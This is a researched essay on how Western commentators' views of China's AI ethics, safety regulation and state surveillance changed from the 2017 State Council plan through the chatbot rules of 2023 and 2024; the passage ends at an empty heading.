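# How Western views of China's AI ethics and safety changed, 2017–2026

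## China's 2017 AI plan and how Western readers took it

Since 2017, Western executives, officials, analysts and journalists have disagreed about whether China takes the ethics and safety of artificial intelligence (AI) seriously. AI ethics means principles and rules for how AI should treat people, such as privacy, fairness and accountability. AI safety means preventing harm caused by AI systems themselves, from everyday failures to catastrophes. In the late 2010s, many of them thought China placed few limits on AI. By 2023, some argued instead that China regulated AI more than the United States did. Since the rise of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, the debate has turned to the safety of Chinese models and the meaning of Chinese rules. An early reference point is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 Plan), which the State Council, China's cabinet,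 released on 20 July 2017.

Whether China neglects AI ethics and safety depends on four questions. Do rules exist? Do they bind the state as well as private firms? Do they address catastrophic risk, such as an AI system that escapes human control or helps someone build a biological weapon? And does anyone enforce them? The answers can differ. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, write that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and that an official framework that discusses biological weapons and loss of human control is only guidance. People who cite police cameras and people who cite a privacy law may think they disagree when both are right about China.

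The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) makes this worse because it means both "safety" and "security". Sheehan and Singer note that its meaning ranges from extreme risks to the cybersecurity of models and the policing of political content. In China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), Alex Colville argues that, among the things the word covers, Chinese AI standards give priority to the regime's political security. The ambiguity was already in the Chinese original of the Plan, the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), which uses *anquan* for "safe" in "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI, "security" in "national security", and "safety" in "public safety".

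The recorded Western views come mostly from people who wrote or spoke about technology and security professionally, many of them American, so they are a poor guide to public opinion. The National Interest's *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, an essay written to warn about Chinese progress, starts by complaining that most Americans believe their country's technological lead is unassailable.

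### What the State Council planned

Four specialists on Chinese technology policy translated the whole plan, and DigiChina published their translation on 1 August 2017 as *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017). The plan's best-known aim was to make China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The State Council set three steps toward it, each with a target for law and ethics as well as targets for technology and industry.

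| By | Technology and industry | Law and ethics |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced world levels; core AI industry above 150 billion RMB | First ethical norms, policies and regulations, in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; core industry above 400 billion RMB | First AI laws and regulations, ethical norms and policy systems; ability to assess and control AI *anquan* |
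| 2030 | World-leading theory, technology and applications; core industry above 1 trillion RMB (about $150 billion at the time) | More comprehensive laws and regulations, and a fuller system of ethical norms and policy |

The Plan gives more detail in a later section, "Guarantee measures". The State Council called for research on civil and criminal liability for AI applications and on the protection of privacy and property. It wanted "a traceability and accountability system" that would settle who holds which rights and duties, and a code of conduct for people who design AI products. Safety rules would come soonest for self-driving cars and service robots, which were closer to everyday use. The State Council also proposed two-tier supervision of algorithms, in which designers would answer for how they built a system and regulators would also watch how it worked in use. It promised tougher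 penalties for data abuse, privacy violations and unethical conduct.

These were instructions to make rules. Nobody could sue or fine a company under them, and China's binding AI rules came later. The State Council also wanted growth. It titled the section "Develop laws, regulations, and ethical norms that promote the development of AI", and it wanted early safety rules for cars and robots to lay a legal foundation for their rapid use. The plan barely mentions catastrophic risk. The closest it comes is a promise to study "robot alienation", which presumably means machines departing from their makers' purposes, as a problem common to all countries.

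The Plan encourages the state's own use of AI rather than limiting it. The State Council promoted AI for "social governance", a term that covers administration, courts, cities and the environment, and claimed that AI could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and would be "irreplaceable" in keeping society stable. A separate section on public safety calls for video analysis, biometric identification and smart police products for community management, criminal investigation and counter-terrorism. The guarantee measures set no matching limit on the police. The text gave readers good reason to worry about surveillance.

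### A race, and a Sputnik

The first American reports treated the Plan as part of a race. On the day of its release, AI Business published *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030* (2017), an account credited to The New York Times. The article described Chinese ambitions as ranging "from the anodyne to the dystopian" and mentioned guided missiles, the tracking of people on closed-circuit cameras, internet censorship and crime prediction. Missiles and censorship do not appear in the Plan, though defence equipment and police monitoring do. The article listed the technological goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030 but omitted the legal and ethical goals for those years.

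In the same report, two professors who had advised the Chinese government told the newspaper that AlphaGo had been a sort of "Sputnik moment" for China. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean master Lee Se-dol at the board game Go in 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in 2017. The professors were comparing its effect on China to that of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that pushed the United States into the space race. Axios repeated the phrase in *China declares AI war with U.S*. Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding report in *Beyond The AI Arms Race* that Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, wanted China's advances to be a Sputnik moment for the United States. They also quote Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google's parent company, who warned in 2017 that by 2030 the Chinese would "dominate the industries of AI".

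Much of the Western commentary was an argument about American budgets, which may be why it left out the Plan's law and ethics targets. Axios contrasted expected Chinese spending with the Trump administration's attempts to cut government science. Clark (2017) made the same complaint in his newsletter four days after the Plan came out, in *China launches a national AI strategy following AlphaGo Sputnik moment*. Allen, in *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*, warned that the United States might lose without new money and a strategic vision. Discussing Chinese liability law would not have supported any of these arguments. Timing may also have mattered, since DigiChina's full translation came twelve days after the Plan.

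Some specialists objected to the general tone. In New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), two analysts of Chinese technology complained of "numerous unfounded reports" that China had already passed the United States, and observed that the media had seized on the 2030 goal. They counted regulation among the Plan's "less flashy goals". When the wider discussion did turn to values, it often focused on fear of the Chinese government itself. Axios' *The stakes for who wins the AI race* (2018) quoted The Economist on the prospect of a worldwide "technosystem" conceived and partly controlled by an authoritarian regime.

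### Loose rules as a Chinese advantage

The belief that weak regulation would help China win slightly predates the Plan. In Axios' *China will win the AI race* (2017), the entrepreneur Azeem Azhar judged China equal or ahead in research and talent, data, regulation, and public enthusiasm. The page is dated 21 June 2017, a month before the Plan, although its web address contains a later date. Azhar wrote that Chinese platforms held data "unburdened by even lax American views of privacy", and that Chinese researchers "may face a less meticulous environment" once governments tried to regulate privacy and bias. His evidence on regulation was a gene therapy that China had brought to market in 2003 under what he called a more laissez-faire approach. He cited no Chinese rules on data or AI.

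The political scientist Ian Bremmer forecast the opposite in the same series. In Axios' *The U.S. will win the AI race (with caveats)* (2017), he expected private companies to control the technology and doubted that any government could regulate them effectively. On that view, the difference between Chinese and American rules mattered less.

The best-known version of the worry came from Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, on 10 April 2018. He was testifying to the Senate after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked him which new laws would help and which would not. Zuckerberg favoured simple explanations of how companies use data and full control for users over what they share, according to CNN's transcript, *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg Testifies Before Congress* (2018). He said companies should obtain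 "special consent" for face recognition, but American firms still had to be able to innovate, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors" and others with "different regimes".

Zuckerberg's claim was milder than people often took it to be. He accepted a consent requirement at home and did not say that China had no rules. He also gave no evidence about what the Chinese rules were, and he had a commercial interest in the issue. VentureBeat reported that Facebook had been expecting to show a device with face recognition two weeks later, but that privacy concerns had reportedly delayed it.

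VentureBeat then used the remark in a broader argument. It noted that the Chinese face-recognition company SenseTime had just raised $600 million, and that SenseTime and its rival Face++ both worked with a government that had a facial database of 1.3 billion citizens. It also cited the futurist Amy Webb, who expected China to surpass the rest of the world in AI by the end of 2018. These facts are good evidence of how freely the Chinese state used the technology and how close some firms were to the government, but much weaker evidence of what an ordinary Chinese company could lawfully do with its customers' data, the relevant comparison for Facebook.

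### The translators and Jeffrey Ding

The Plan's translators read it differently. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) paired the translation with a commentary in which Paul Triolo and Graham Webster called the Plan's recognition of the need for legal and ethical principles "uncommonly foresighted". They also warned that Chinese regulation would reflect the government's own ideology and model of rule, so the United States and the European Union needed to work out approaches that reflected theirs.

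Their co-authors were even more guarded. Rogier Creemers compared the Plan to a "Santa's list" and thought that some of its phrases were included to placate rival parts of the bureaucracy, which is a reason not to read too much into any single sentence about ethics. He added that drafting such a document takes political capital and that considerable resources would follow. Elsa Kania pointed out that the authorities were already using face recognition to track down criminals and dissidents. On this reading, a government could think early about rules for AI and also intend to use AI for control.

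In March 2018 the claim that China ignored the subject met a direct challenge. Jeffrey Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China’s AI Dream*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, listed four myths about Chinese AI. One was that the Chinese had "little to no discussion" of AI ethics and safety. (Another was that China was winning the arms race; on Ding's rough index its AI capabilities were about half of America's.)

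Ding treated the myth fairly, and his own counts are the best evidence for it. More than 150 people attended a 2017 conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar, in California. The only one from a Chinese institution was Andrew Ng, who was then at Baidu but had left by the time Ding wrote. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had funded 37 researchers in its AI safety programme, none of them at a Chinese institution. Of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who had signed its open letter to ban autonomous weapons, three were at Chinese institutions, all at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Ding's report also put China's share of the world's AI experts at about 13 percent. A proportional share would have been some 20 people at Asilomar and about 450 names on the letter.

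Those gaps are too large to dismiss, but they measure contact with a small set of Western-led projects. Ding likewise concluded only that China engaged little with Western countries and institutions on AI safety. To study debate inside China, he had to use Chinese sources. In November 2017 researchers at the technology company Tencent and at CAICT, a government-affiliated institute, published a book with a chapter that discussed the Asilomar principles in detail and called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. Chinese researchers were helping to translate *Ethically Aligned Design*, a report from the engineering association IEEE. CAICT also held a seminar attended by representatives of the Supreme People's Court. There, the dean of Tsinghua University's law school argued that society should embrace AI without excessive worry, and another legal scholar urged his colleagues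 to tackle the problems early.

A book, a translation and a seminar are enough to refute "little to no discussion", but they don't show that the discussion had any power over companies or ministries. Ding noted that other Chinese AI leaders dismissed calls for regulation. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, which fits Ding's picture of a real but small discussion.

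Ding also doubted the premise behind Azhar's forecast. He wrote that, because of a new data protection law, the supposed advantage of lax privacy protections "may no longer hold true". He did not extend this argument to the state, and his report describes expansive surveillance experiments in Xinjiang and a facial recognition database that the Ministry of Public Security was reportedly building.

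He also found Chinese authors who treated rules as a way to compete. The Tencent and CAICT book urged China to go from follower to leader in AI legislation and to help write the ethical guidelines, partly to seize the strategic high ground. A similar effort was under way in technical standards, where a director at the Chinese company Huawei had won a contest to chair a new international committee on AI. The committee was due to meet for the first time in Beijing in April 2018.

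## Kai-Fu Lee's AI Superpowers and the picture of a China without rules, 2018–2020

Six months after Ding's report, Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers: China, Silicon Valley, and the New World Order* (September 2018) reached a far larger audience with a different emphasis. Lee predicted that China would soon match or overtake the United States in AI, partly because its government let new technology spread before settling the arguments about it. A Taiwanese-born computer scientist educated in the United States, he had run Google's Chinese business and now headed Sinovation Ventures, a venture capital firm in Beijing. Senator Mark Warner told Politico it was the best book he had read all year, according to AI4K12's *AI Super Powers*. CBS's *60 Minutes* called Lee "the oracle of A.I.", according to Zuckerman's *Kai-Fu Lee on the Power of A.I. to Transform Humanity*.

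### Discovery, implementation and data

Lee's argument starts with deep learning, a method by which a program learns one kind of task from a huge number of examples. In an October 2018 talk, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, he called it the only real breakthrough in sixty-two years of AI. He said another might come, probably led by Americans, but nobody could predict when. Until then, companies could make money by applying what researchers already knew. He described this as a move from an era of discovery to an era of implementation, and told the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that what mattered now was "speed, execution, capital, and access to a large amount of data".

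Lee thought China was ahead in engineers, entrepreneurs and data. The United States had about ten times as many of the very best experts, but implementation needs large numbers of competent engineers, and China had more of those. Its entrepreneurs also competed harder. He told the Council that China had three to four times as many users as the United States, and that each produced three to four times as much data because Chinese people paid, shopped and hired bicycles through their phones. Multiplying the two gave China roughly a tenfold advantage. The estimate of data per user looks like a guess, and without it the advantage would be only three- to fourfold.

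The last factor was the government, which Lee called "techno-utilitarian" in a June 2018 McKinsey Global Institute interview, *Kai-Fu Lee’s perspectives on two global leaders in artificial intelligence*. He said Chinese officials think, "Let's get the technology out there", and correct course as problems come up. Western countries, he said, wanted to debate privacy, security, bias and explainability first, and American truckers would ask the president to slow things down, while in China it was "full speed ahead with AI". Early release also supports the argument about data, since a company that launches sooner collects data and improves its product sooner.

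The term "techno-utilitarian" describes when rules arrive but leaves open how strict they will be, and a government that corrects course might do so sharply. Lee's forecasts were also less sweeping than his slogan. He told McKinsey that the United States was five years or more ahead in most business uses of AI and also led in internet AI, though China was catching up there. He considered self-driving vehicles and other machines that move a 50–50 contest. He expected China to win in "perception AI", which uses cameras and sensors, and this was the only forecast he based mainly on people's willingness to give up privacy.

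Lee was careful about privacy too. When the Council's moderator asked whether Chinese people were more comfortable with data collection, he agreed that Americans worried more, but said that Chinese consumers were "beginning to learn about privacy" and were asking for it. He added that some laws were appearing and that "the sale of data is actually considered criminal". He was broadly right. China had made some unlawful sales of personal information a crime in 2009 and widened the offence in 2015, and its Cybersecurity Law of 2017 required online services to get consent before collecting personal data. According to the China-Britain Business Council, Lee expected China to eventually adopt something like the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), though probably weaker.

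He had much less to say about the state. Elizabeth Economy, a China specialist at the Council, asked whether he worried about AI as a tool of repression and whether he discussed limits on it with officials. Lee replied that no government consulted him on anything and that he was "happy to be left alone" with his investing and technology. He did not say whether he worried about repression. Within nine months he had reportedly sent written comments to a Chinese government committee on AI governance, as Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues noted in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019). He also had money at stake, since Sinovation invested almost entirely in China and AI was its biggest field.

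### The reviewers

Several reviewers accepted that China's loose approach to privacy was an advantage. Chandler (2018) wrote in Fortune, in *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, that Chinese consumers "seem to have fewer qualms about trading privacy for convenience". Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, drew on this view in his review, *AI Superpowers*, to advise the United States to avoid "the European path of making less data available".

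Atkinson himself gave a good reason to doubt the urgency. An extra picture helps a program that tells cats from dogs much more when it has a million pictures than when it has a billion, so a tenfold lead in data may produce only a small lead in quality. His claim that Chinese elites "are not warning about the potential downsides of AI" was weaker, because Tencent and CAICT researchers had warned about them in their 2017 book.

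Other reviewers objected to what Lee had left out. The Economist's reviewer, reprinted in Star Tribune's *Business bookshelf* (2018), called values "the missing character in Lee's narrative" and thought that Chinese people might resist government surveillance as they grew richer. In Germany, Müller listed internet censorship, AI-powered surveillance and the ethics of data privacy among the subjects Lee avoided. Zhang, in *Techno Dystopia*, objected that Lee described a shop of the future where a trolley recognises its customers and greets them by name, but did not consider what an authoritarian government might do with the same cameras.

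Zhang, who taught at Hong Kong Baptist University, also noticed that the book makes democracy look like an obstacle. Lee expected self-driving cars to spread quickly in China because its government would put them on the road and deal with job losses and ethical problems along the way. She responded by pointing to the bicycle-sharing boom he had praised. Many of the companies soon stopped operating and left unclaimed bicycles across the cities they had served, which suggested to her that a slower system might waste less.

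The admirers and the critics disagreed about whether Chinese permissiveness was good, but they mostly assumed it existed. None of these five reviewers named a Chinese privacy law.

### Green lights

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, and Eric Schmidt made the case forcefully in an essay that exists in two versions. Allison alone signed the first, in The National Interest, and thanked a technology leader who wished to stay anonymous. References to recent events date it to late 2019, and it is probably the essay that the magazine printed in January 2020 as *The Clash of AI Superpowers*. Both men signed the second version, the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* (August 2020). Schmidt was almost certainly the anonymous leader, because both versions describe the same collaboration in nearly the same words. He chaired the National Security Commission on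 Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to develop a strategy for keeping America's lead, and the two men offered their essay to help with its work.

They took much from Lee, including the era of implementation and the comparison of Chinese data to Saudi oil. They turned his remarks about a government that acts first into a general contrast between two systems. China's "government, laws and regulations, public attitudes about privacy" and its companies' closeness to the state were "all green lights" for AI, they wrote, while in the United States and Europe "yellow and red lights abound".

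As evidence, they wrote that Chinese people willing to share personal data outnumbered the unwilling by five to one, while Americans split evenly. They also wrote that San Francisco had banned face recognition, though the ban covered only the city's own agencies and police, while the Communist Party had given China's four leading face-recognition firms access to a database of more than 1.4 billion photographs. The passage gives no example for "laws and regulations".

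One of their figures, an unnamed venture capitalist's estimate that Chinese face-recognition firms had a million times more images than American ones, should have made readers suspicious. If the Chinese firms had only the 1.4 billion photographs, their American rivals would have had 1,400. The Chinese firms would have needed a trillion images for the Americans to have even a million.

Allison and Schmidt did not want the United States to copy China. They called the Party's embrace of AI "a marriage made in hell" and thought Americans had "rightly chosen not to compete" in using it to govern. They also wanted the two countries to explore limits on the race. That December, Pascal and Hwang (2019) went further in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*. They rejected the race as a guide to policy and argued that a mix of competition and cooperation would serve American interests better.

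### Xinjiang and social credit

Allison and Schmidt believed both that Chinese companies faced few limits and that the Chinese government used AI for repression. The second belief had much stronger evidence, above all from Xinjiang, the north-western region that is home to millions of Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Some of that evidence came from Chinese officials. In *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), a report for the Center for a New American Security, Gregory Allen quoted a general of the People's Armed Police who boasted of using big data, face recognition and a database of "all terrorists" in Xinjiang, and claimed to have intercepted 1,200 terror organisations. Even if that number is wrong, the general's account is evidence that the police had these tools. Allen described the Uighurs' treatment as "extraordinary persecution aided by AI surveillance technology".

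Chinese research also supported the alarming reports. TechNode, an English-language news site on Chinese technology, reported that state-funded researchers had published a paper in August 2018 on AI models that could identify a person's ethnicity. Such models sort people into groups for profiling, which goes well beyond verifying someone's identity. The reports were right on their central point, that the state was using AI against an ethnic minority.

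Western accounts of the social credit system were much less reliable. The State Council had outlined it in 2014 as a way to make people and companies honour their legal and financial obligations. Officials were running a patchwork of blacklists, company records and local trials, most of which needed little or no AI. These could still hurt people, as when courts barred debtors who defied their judgments from buying air and high-speed rail tickets. Many journalists and politicians described a single score, often calculated by AI, that would rank every citizen by 2020, but no such national score existed. Vice President Mike Pence called the system "Orwellian" in October 2018. Foreign reports also often confused the official schemes with Sesame Credit, a commercial scoring product from an Alibaba affiliate.

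A government that showed little respect for privacy in Xinjiang could still restrict how companies used personal data, because officials have different reasons to restrain companies and the police. One contributor to ChinaFile's *China May Become the World's Leader in AI. But at What Cost?*, a 2018 discussion among specialists, recognized this. Chinese standards officials had just admitted that the rules on consent were inadequate, because AI could infer facts about many people from one person's data. Online lenders, for example, were harassing the friends of late payers with automated calls, and the contributor expected the authorities to ban such practices soon. Meanwhile, the police in Shenzhen were showing jaywalkers' faces on large screens at junctions, and nobody in the discussion expected the government to stop them.

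Consumers' anger at a predatory lender is a problem for the Party, and punishing the lender does the Party little harm, whereas police surveillance serves it directly. Censorship gave officials another reason to regulate companies strictly. Another ChinaFile contributor described the pressure on companies to obey laws on content and on handing over data, and SenseTime was already selling a product that it claimed could screen out text the authorities considered sensitive. On political speech, at least, Chinese companies had never been loosely regulated, though a third contributor to the same discussion listed "relatively loose Internet regulation" among China's strengths.

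### The first corrections

Allen's report was one of the earliest American attempts to correct the picture. He had made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 to meet officials, military researchers and executives, and he came to believe that "prevailing views in American commentary" were far from the facts. He found that Chinese officials were worried about AI. Fu Ying, a senior legislator and former diplomat, told a conference in July 2018 that countries should cooperate to "preemptively prevent the threat of AI". Two months later CAICT urged the government to avoid arms races. A scholar at a military think tank privately supported something like arms control for AI in cybersecurity and robotics, though he thought it would be hard to monitor.

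Allen compared these statements with China's conduct. China was exporting armed drones, and an executive at one of its largest defence companies had predicted that "there will be no people fighting" on future battlefields. In April 2018 Chinese diplomats supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons but defined the weapons so narrowly that Allen thought the ban would be useless. He did not conclude that the worry was fake, since governments have often lamented arms races while taking part in them.

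He also weakened Lee's argument about data by pointing out that health records don't help a driverless car and that developers can sometimes replace real data with simulations. But he did not dispute the belief about regulation. He wrote that China hoped to build a lasting advantage on computing power, larger datasets and "a more favorable regulatory environment".

On 28 May 2019, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute backed by the science ministry, released the Beijing AI Principles. Peking University, Tsinghua University, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent endorsed them. The principles covered research, use and governance. They called for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race" and for long-term attention to the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-like abilities) and superintelligence (AI that surpasses people).

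On 17 June an expert committee set up by the science ministry followed with eight principles, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) gives in full. The committee asked developers to remove bias from data and algorithms, to let people withdraw permission to use their personal data, and to make systems auditable and traceable. Under "agile governance" it called for continued research into risks from "increasingly advanced AI". The translators translated *anquan* as "safe/secure". The committee named no penalties or regulator. It asked for respect for human rights and for "safeguarding societal security" in the same clause, and did not say what should happen when the police think the two conflict.

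The Beijing principles surprised many Western readers. MIT Technology Review ran the headline "Why does Beijing suddenly care about AI ethics?", although the State Council had promised ethical norms two years earlier. TechNode's writer thought the principles had more substance than those the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had issued six days earlier. The writer believed they were probably written in good faith, but found the document "hard to take seriously" given China's ethnic profiling and mass surveillance.

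Daly and colleagues compared these efforts with those of other governments in a survey dated 28 June 2019. Among the large jurisdictions they studied, China and the European Union had produced the most state-backed initiatives on AI ethics and governance, and seemed "most advanced" in considering it. This would have surprised readers who had learned about China from *AI Superpowers*. The US government had been less active until an executive order that February, though American companies and non-profits had done more.

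The comparison by Daly and colleagues was also limited, because it looked at how much governments had written about ethics. They stated plainly that the Chinese principles lacked legal force, as did most such documents elsewhere, and they warned of "ethics washing", the use of ethical language to cover for bad practice. One of the eight co-authors regularly helped to draft Chinese government plans on AI, so he brought useful knowledge but was not a detached judge.

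Later researchers looked more closely at the gap between China's AI principles and its practice. Huw Roberts and colleagues, in *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (2020), found that China was strengthening privacy protection against companies while keeping broad exceptions for the government. In *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021), Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, described a conflict between the country's ethical commitments and the party-state's desire to use AI for economic growth and social control.

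## The view that China regulated AI more than the United States, 2021–2024

The AI principles that Chinese bodies published in 2019 were not binding. Between August 2021 and July 2023, Chinese authorities issued four sets of binding rules on personal data, recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots, with penalties for companies that broke them. Congress passed nothing comparable in those years. By mid-2023 several American specialists were saying that Chinese AI companies had more rules to follow than their American rivals, nearly the opposite of what Allison and Schmidt had said in 2020. This was correct for commercial services, but people then used it to support larger claims about safety, for which the evidence was mixed.

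### Four sets of rules

China's legislature passed the Personal Information Protection Law on 20 August 2021, and it took effect on 1 November. Companies need consent, or one of a few other legal grounds, to process someone's data. If they rely on consent to process sensitive data, such as face scans, they must ask for it separately. A company that uses software to make decisions about people must keep the results fair, and may not use it to charge some customers unreasonably more than others. People can demand an explanation of an automated decision that greatly affects them. Fines can reach 5 percent of a company's annual turnover, compared with 4 percent under the European Union's GDPR.

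The next rules dealt with the algorithms that choose what people see online. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces them to a Communist Party backlash in 2017 against the news apps of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, whose automated feeds weakened the Party's control of the news. Public anger over the treatment of food delivery workers later led officials to add protections for workers whose schedules are set by algorithms. The rules, which took effect on 1 March 2022, also gave users the right to turn recommendations off and required platforms to "actively transmit positive energy", a Party phrase for cheerful and loyal content.

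These rules created the algorithm registry, a database run by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. Companies must register any algorithm that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, explain how they trained it and on what data, and assess its *anquan* (safety or security) themselves. Some had to make more than five filings for a single app. CAC officials reportedly understood little of the technical detail when they first met companies to discuss the filings, so the companies used metaphors to explain it.

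China's rules on "deep synthesis", Tencent's milder name for deepfakes, took effect on 10 January 2023. Officials had finished the text on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Carnegie Endowment traces official concern about deepfakes to face-swap videos that caught the Chinese public's attention. The rules require providers to label synthetic content that could mislead people, register users under their real names and prompt users to get consent from anyone whose personal information they edit.

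The CAC decided it needed another set of rules for chatbots and published a draft on 11 April 2023. The final measures came out on 13 July and took effect on 15 August.

| | April 2023 draft | July 2023 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Products for the public, including their research and development | Services to the public in mainland China; work that stays in-house is exempt |
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective steps to improve these qualities |
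| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take effective steps to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Unlawful output | Retrain the model within three months to stop a repeat | Correct the problem, for example by retraining; no fixed deadline |
| Assessment and filing | All public services | Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |

Sheehan had called the draft's demand for accurate data potentially impossible to meet, because developers train chatbots on text from millions of websites. His study appeared three days before the final measures, and he later added a note that these were "significantly less restrictive". He had also described Chinese scholars, companies and officials actively debating how to control content without crushing a young industry. Officials gave way on accuracy and research but kept the requirement that chatbots uphold "core socialist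 values", which suggests that this requirement mattered most to them.

### Getting a chatbot approved

The July measures required companies to assess a chatbot's safety and file it with the CAC before opening it to the Chinese public, but they did not define a pass. TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, provided the details on 29 February 2024 in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003. The document is formally a technical reference, but SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes it as setting a clear standard for the assessment. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and a research institute of the police ministry helped to draft it.

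The start-up first needed a model. It could train its own or use one that another company had already filed. In practice this excluded GPT-4, since the CAC had approved no foreign model. If the start-up trained its own, it had to sample each source of training data and reject any source in which more than 5 percent was "illegal and unhealthy information". It also needed the consent of people whose personal information appeared in the data, which would be hard to get for text copied from much of the internet.

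The start-up then had to test its chatbot. A later revision of Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023) gives the main thresholds. The start-up needed a library of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering content and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It had to put at least 1,000 of those questions to the chatbot, and at least 90 percent of the answers had to be free of all 31 risks on TC260's list.

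Two other question banks tested refusals, using a sample of at least 300 questions from each. The chatbot had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. Without the second limit, a chatbot that refused everything would pass. The questions it should answer included some about China's political system and history, so the start-up could not simply block all political questions.

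The company ran these tests itself or hired someone to run them, and submitted a report with its filing. After launch, it had to keep monitoring its users. Under the standard, as translated in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), a user who entered illegal or unhealthy material three times in a row, or five times in a day, faced suspension. The process was demanding, but companies could pass it, and by the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 generative AI services.

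### American policy in 2023

An American start-up could launch the same product without approval from any federal AI regulator. It still had to obey general laws on fraud, consumer protection and discrimination, so counting only AI laws understates how much the United States regulated AI. But the country had no general federal privacy law, and the government's main guidance on AI risk, a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, was voluntary.

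On 21 July 2023, eight days after the CAC published its final measures, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The companies promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, protect them from theft and develop ways to mark AI-generated content, but no regulator checked the results.

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 went further by requiring companies to report on catastrophic risks, which none of China's four sets of rules did. Developers had to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was more than any model known at the time had used. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Developers also had to share the results of safety tests, including tests of whether the model could make it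 easier to produce biological weapons or could copy itself. The order did not give officials the power to block a release.

### "China will not slow down"

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. A common reply was that America should not stop because China would not. Schmidt had stated the underlying belief in 2021: "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation." In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate that regulation could slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress", though he also asked for a licensing agency for the most powerful models. The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against AI safety regulation, quoted in Transformer's *How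 Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

Some politicians cited China as a reason for the United States to regulate AI. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer called China's efforts a "wake up call to the nation" when he announced plans to regulate AI, and warned against letting a rival write the rules.

Sheehan thought that both sides were ignoring the content of the rules. Many foreign analysts dismissed them because the Party could disregard its own laws, while American politicians cited them to support their own arguments. He found little sign that Xi Jinping had personally managed the rules, and traced many provisions to scholars and think tanks. He also doubted Schumer's premise, because leading the world in AI regulation was only a "nice-to-have" for Beijing. A government trying to impress foreigners probably would not have started with recommendation algorithms, a minor subject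 in the international debate.

*The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023), published in Foreign Affairs that June, was the most direct rebuttal. Helen Toner worked at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, and sat on OpenAI's board; Jeffrey Ding wrote the 2018 report on China's AI dream. They argued that Chinese developers already faced a "far more stringent" political, regulatory and economic environment than American ones. Because developers cannot precisely control what a chatbot says, they have to choose between a useful product and a politically safe one. One Chinese chief executive joked that Chinese chatbots could not even count to ten, since that would include eight and nine, and 89 recalls the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989.

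Toner, Xiao and Ding also believed that China was far behind. Chinese researchers had told them that the country's language models trailed the best American ones by at least two or three years. Of the Chinese models they studied, 17 used chips from the American company Nvidia and only three used Chinese-made chips. DeepSeek later narrowed the gap, which weakened this part of their case, but their description of Chinese rules did not depend on China being behind.

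Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who was advising OpenAI, and Jack Clark, whose newsletter had covered the 2017 Plan and who was by then a co-founder of Anthropic, also criticised the picture of an unregulated China. In the later revision of their paper, they answer Schmidt's remark by saying that China's record "belies this caricature". They were interested in how much technical detail China's rules contained. American and European rules told companies to manage risks without saying how much risk was acceptable, whereas TC260 gave percentages.

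These replies worked well against the claim that regulation would hand the lead to unregulated Chinese companies, but less well against the objection to a pause. The July measures applied to public services and exempted in-house work, so a Chinese laboratory could train as powerful a model as it liked without filing anything, and China could regulate chatbots heavily while refusing to slow its research. *Regulate or Compete?*, an essay on the China factor in American AI policy, offered a better answer by arguing that America's lead was large enough to allow for safeguards even if they slowed innovation. This argument depended on the lead lasting, but not on Chinese restraint.

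### The case that China was still dangerous

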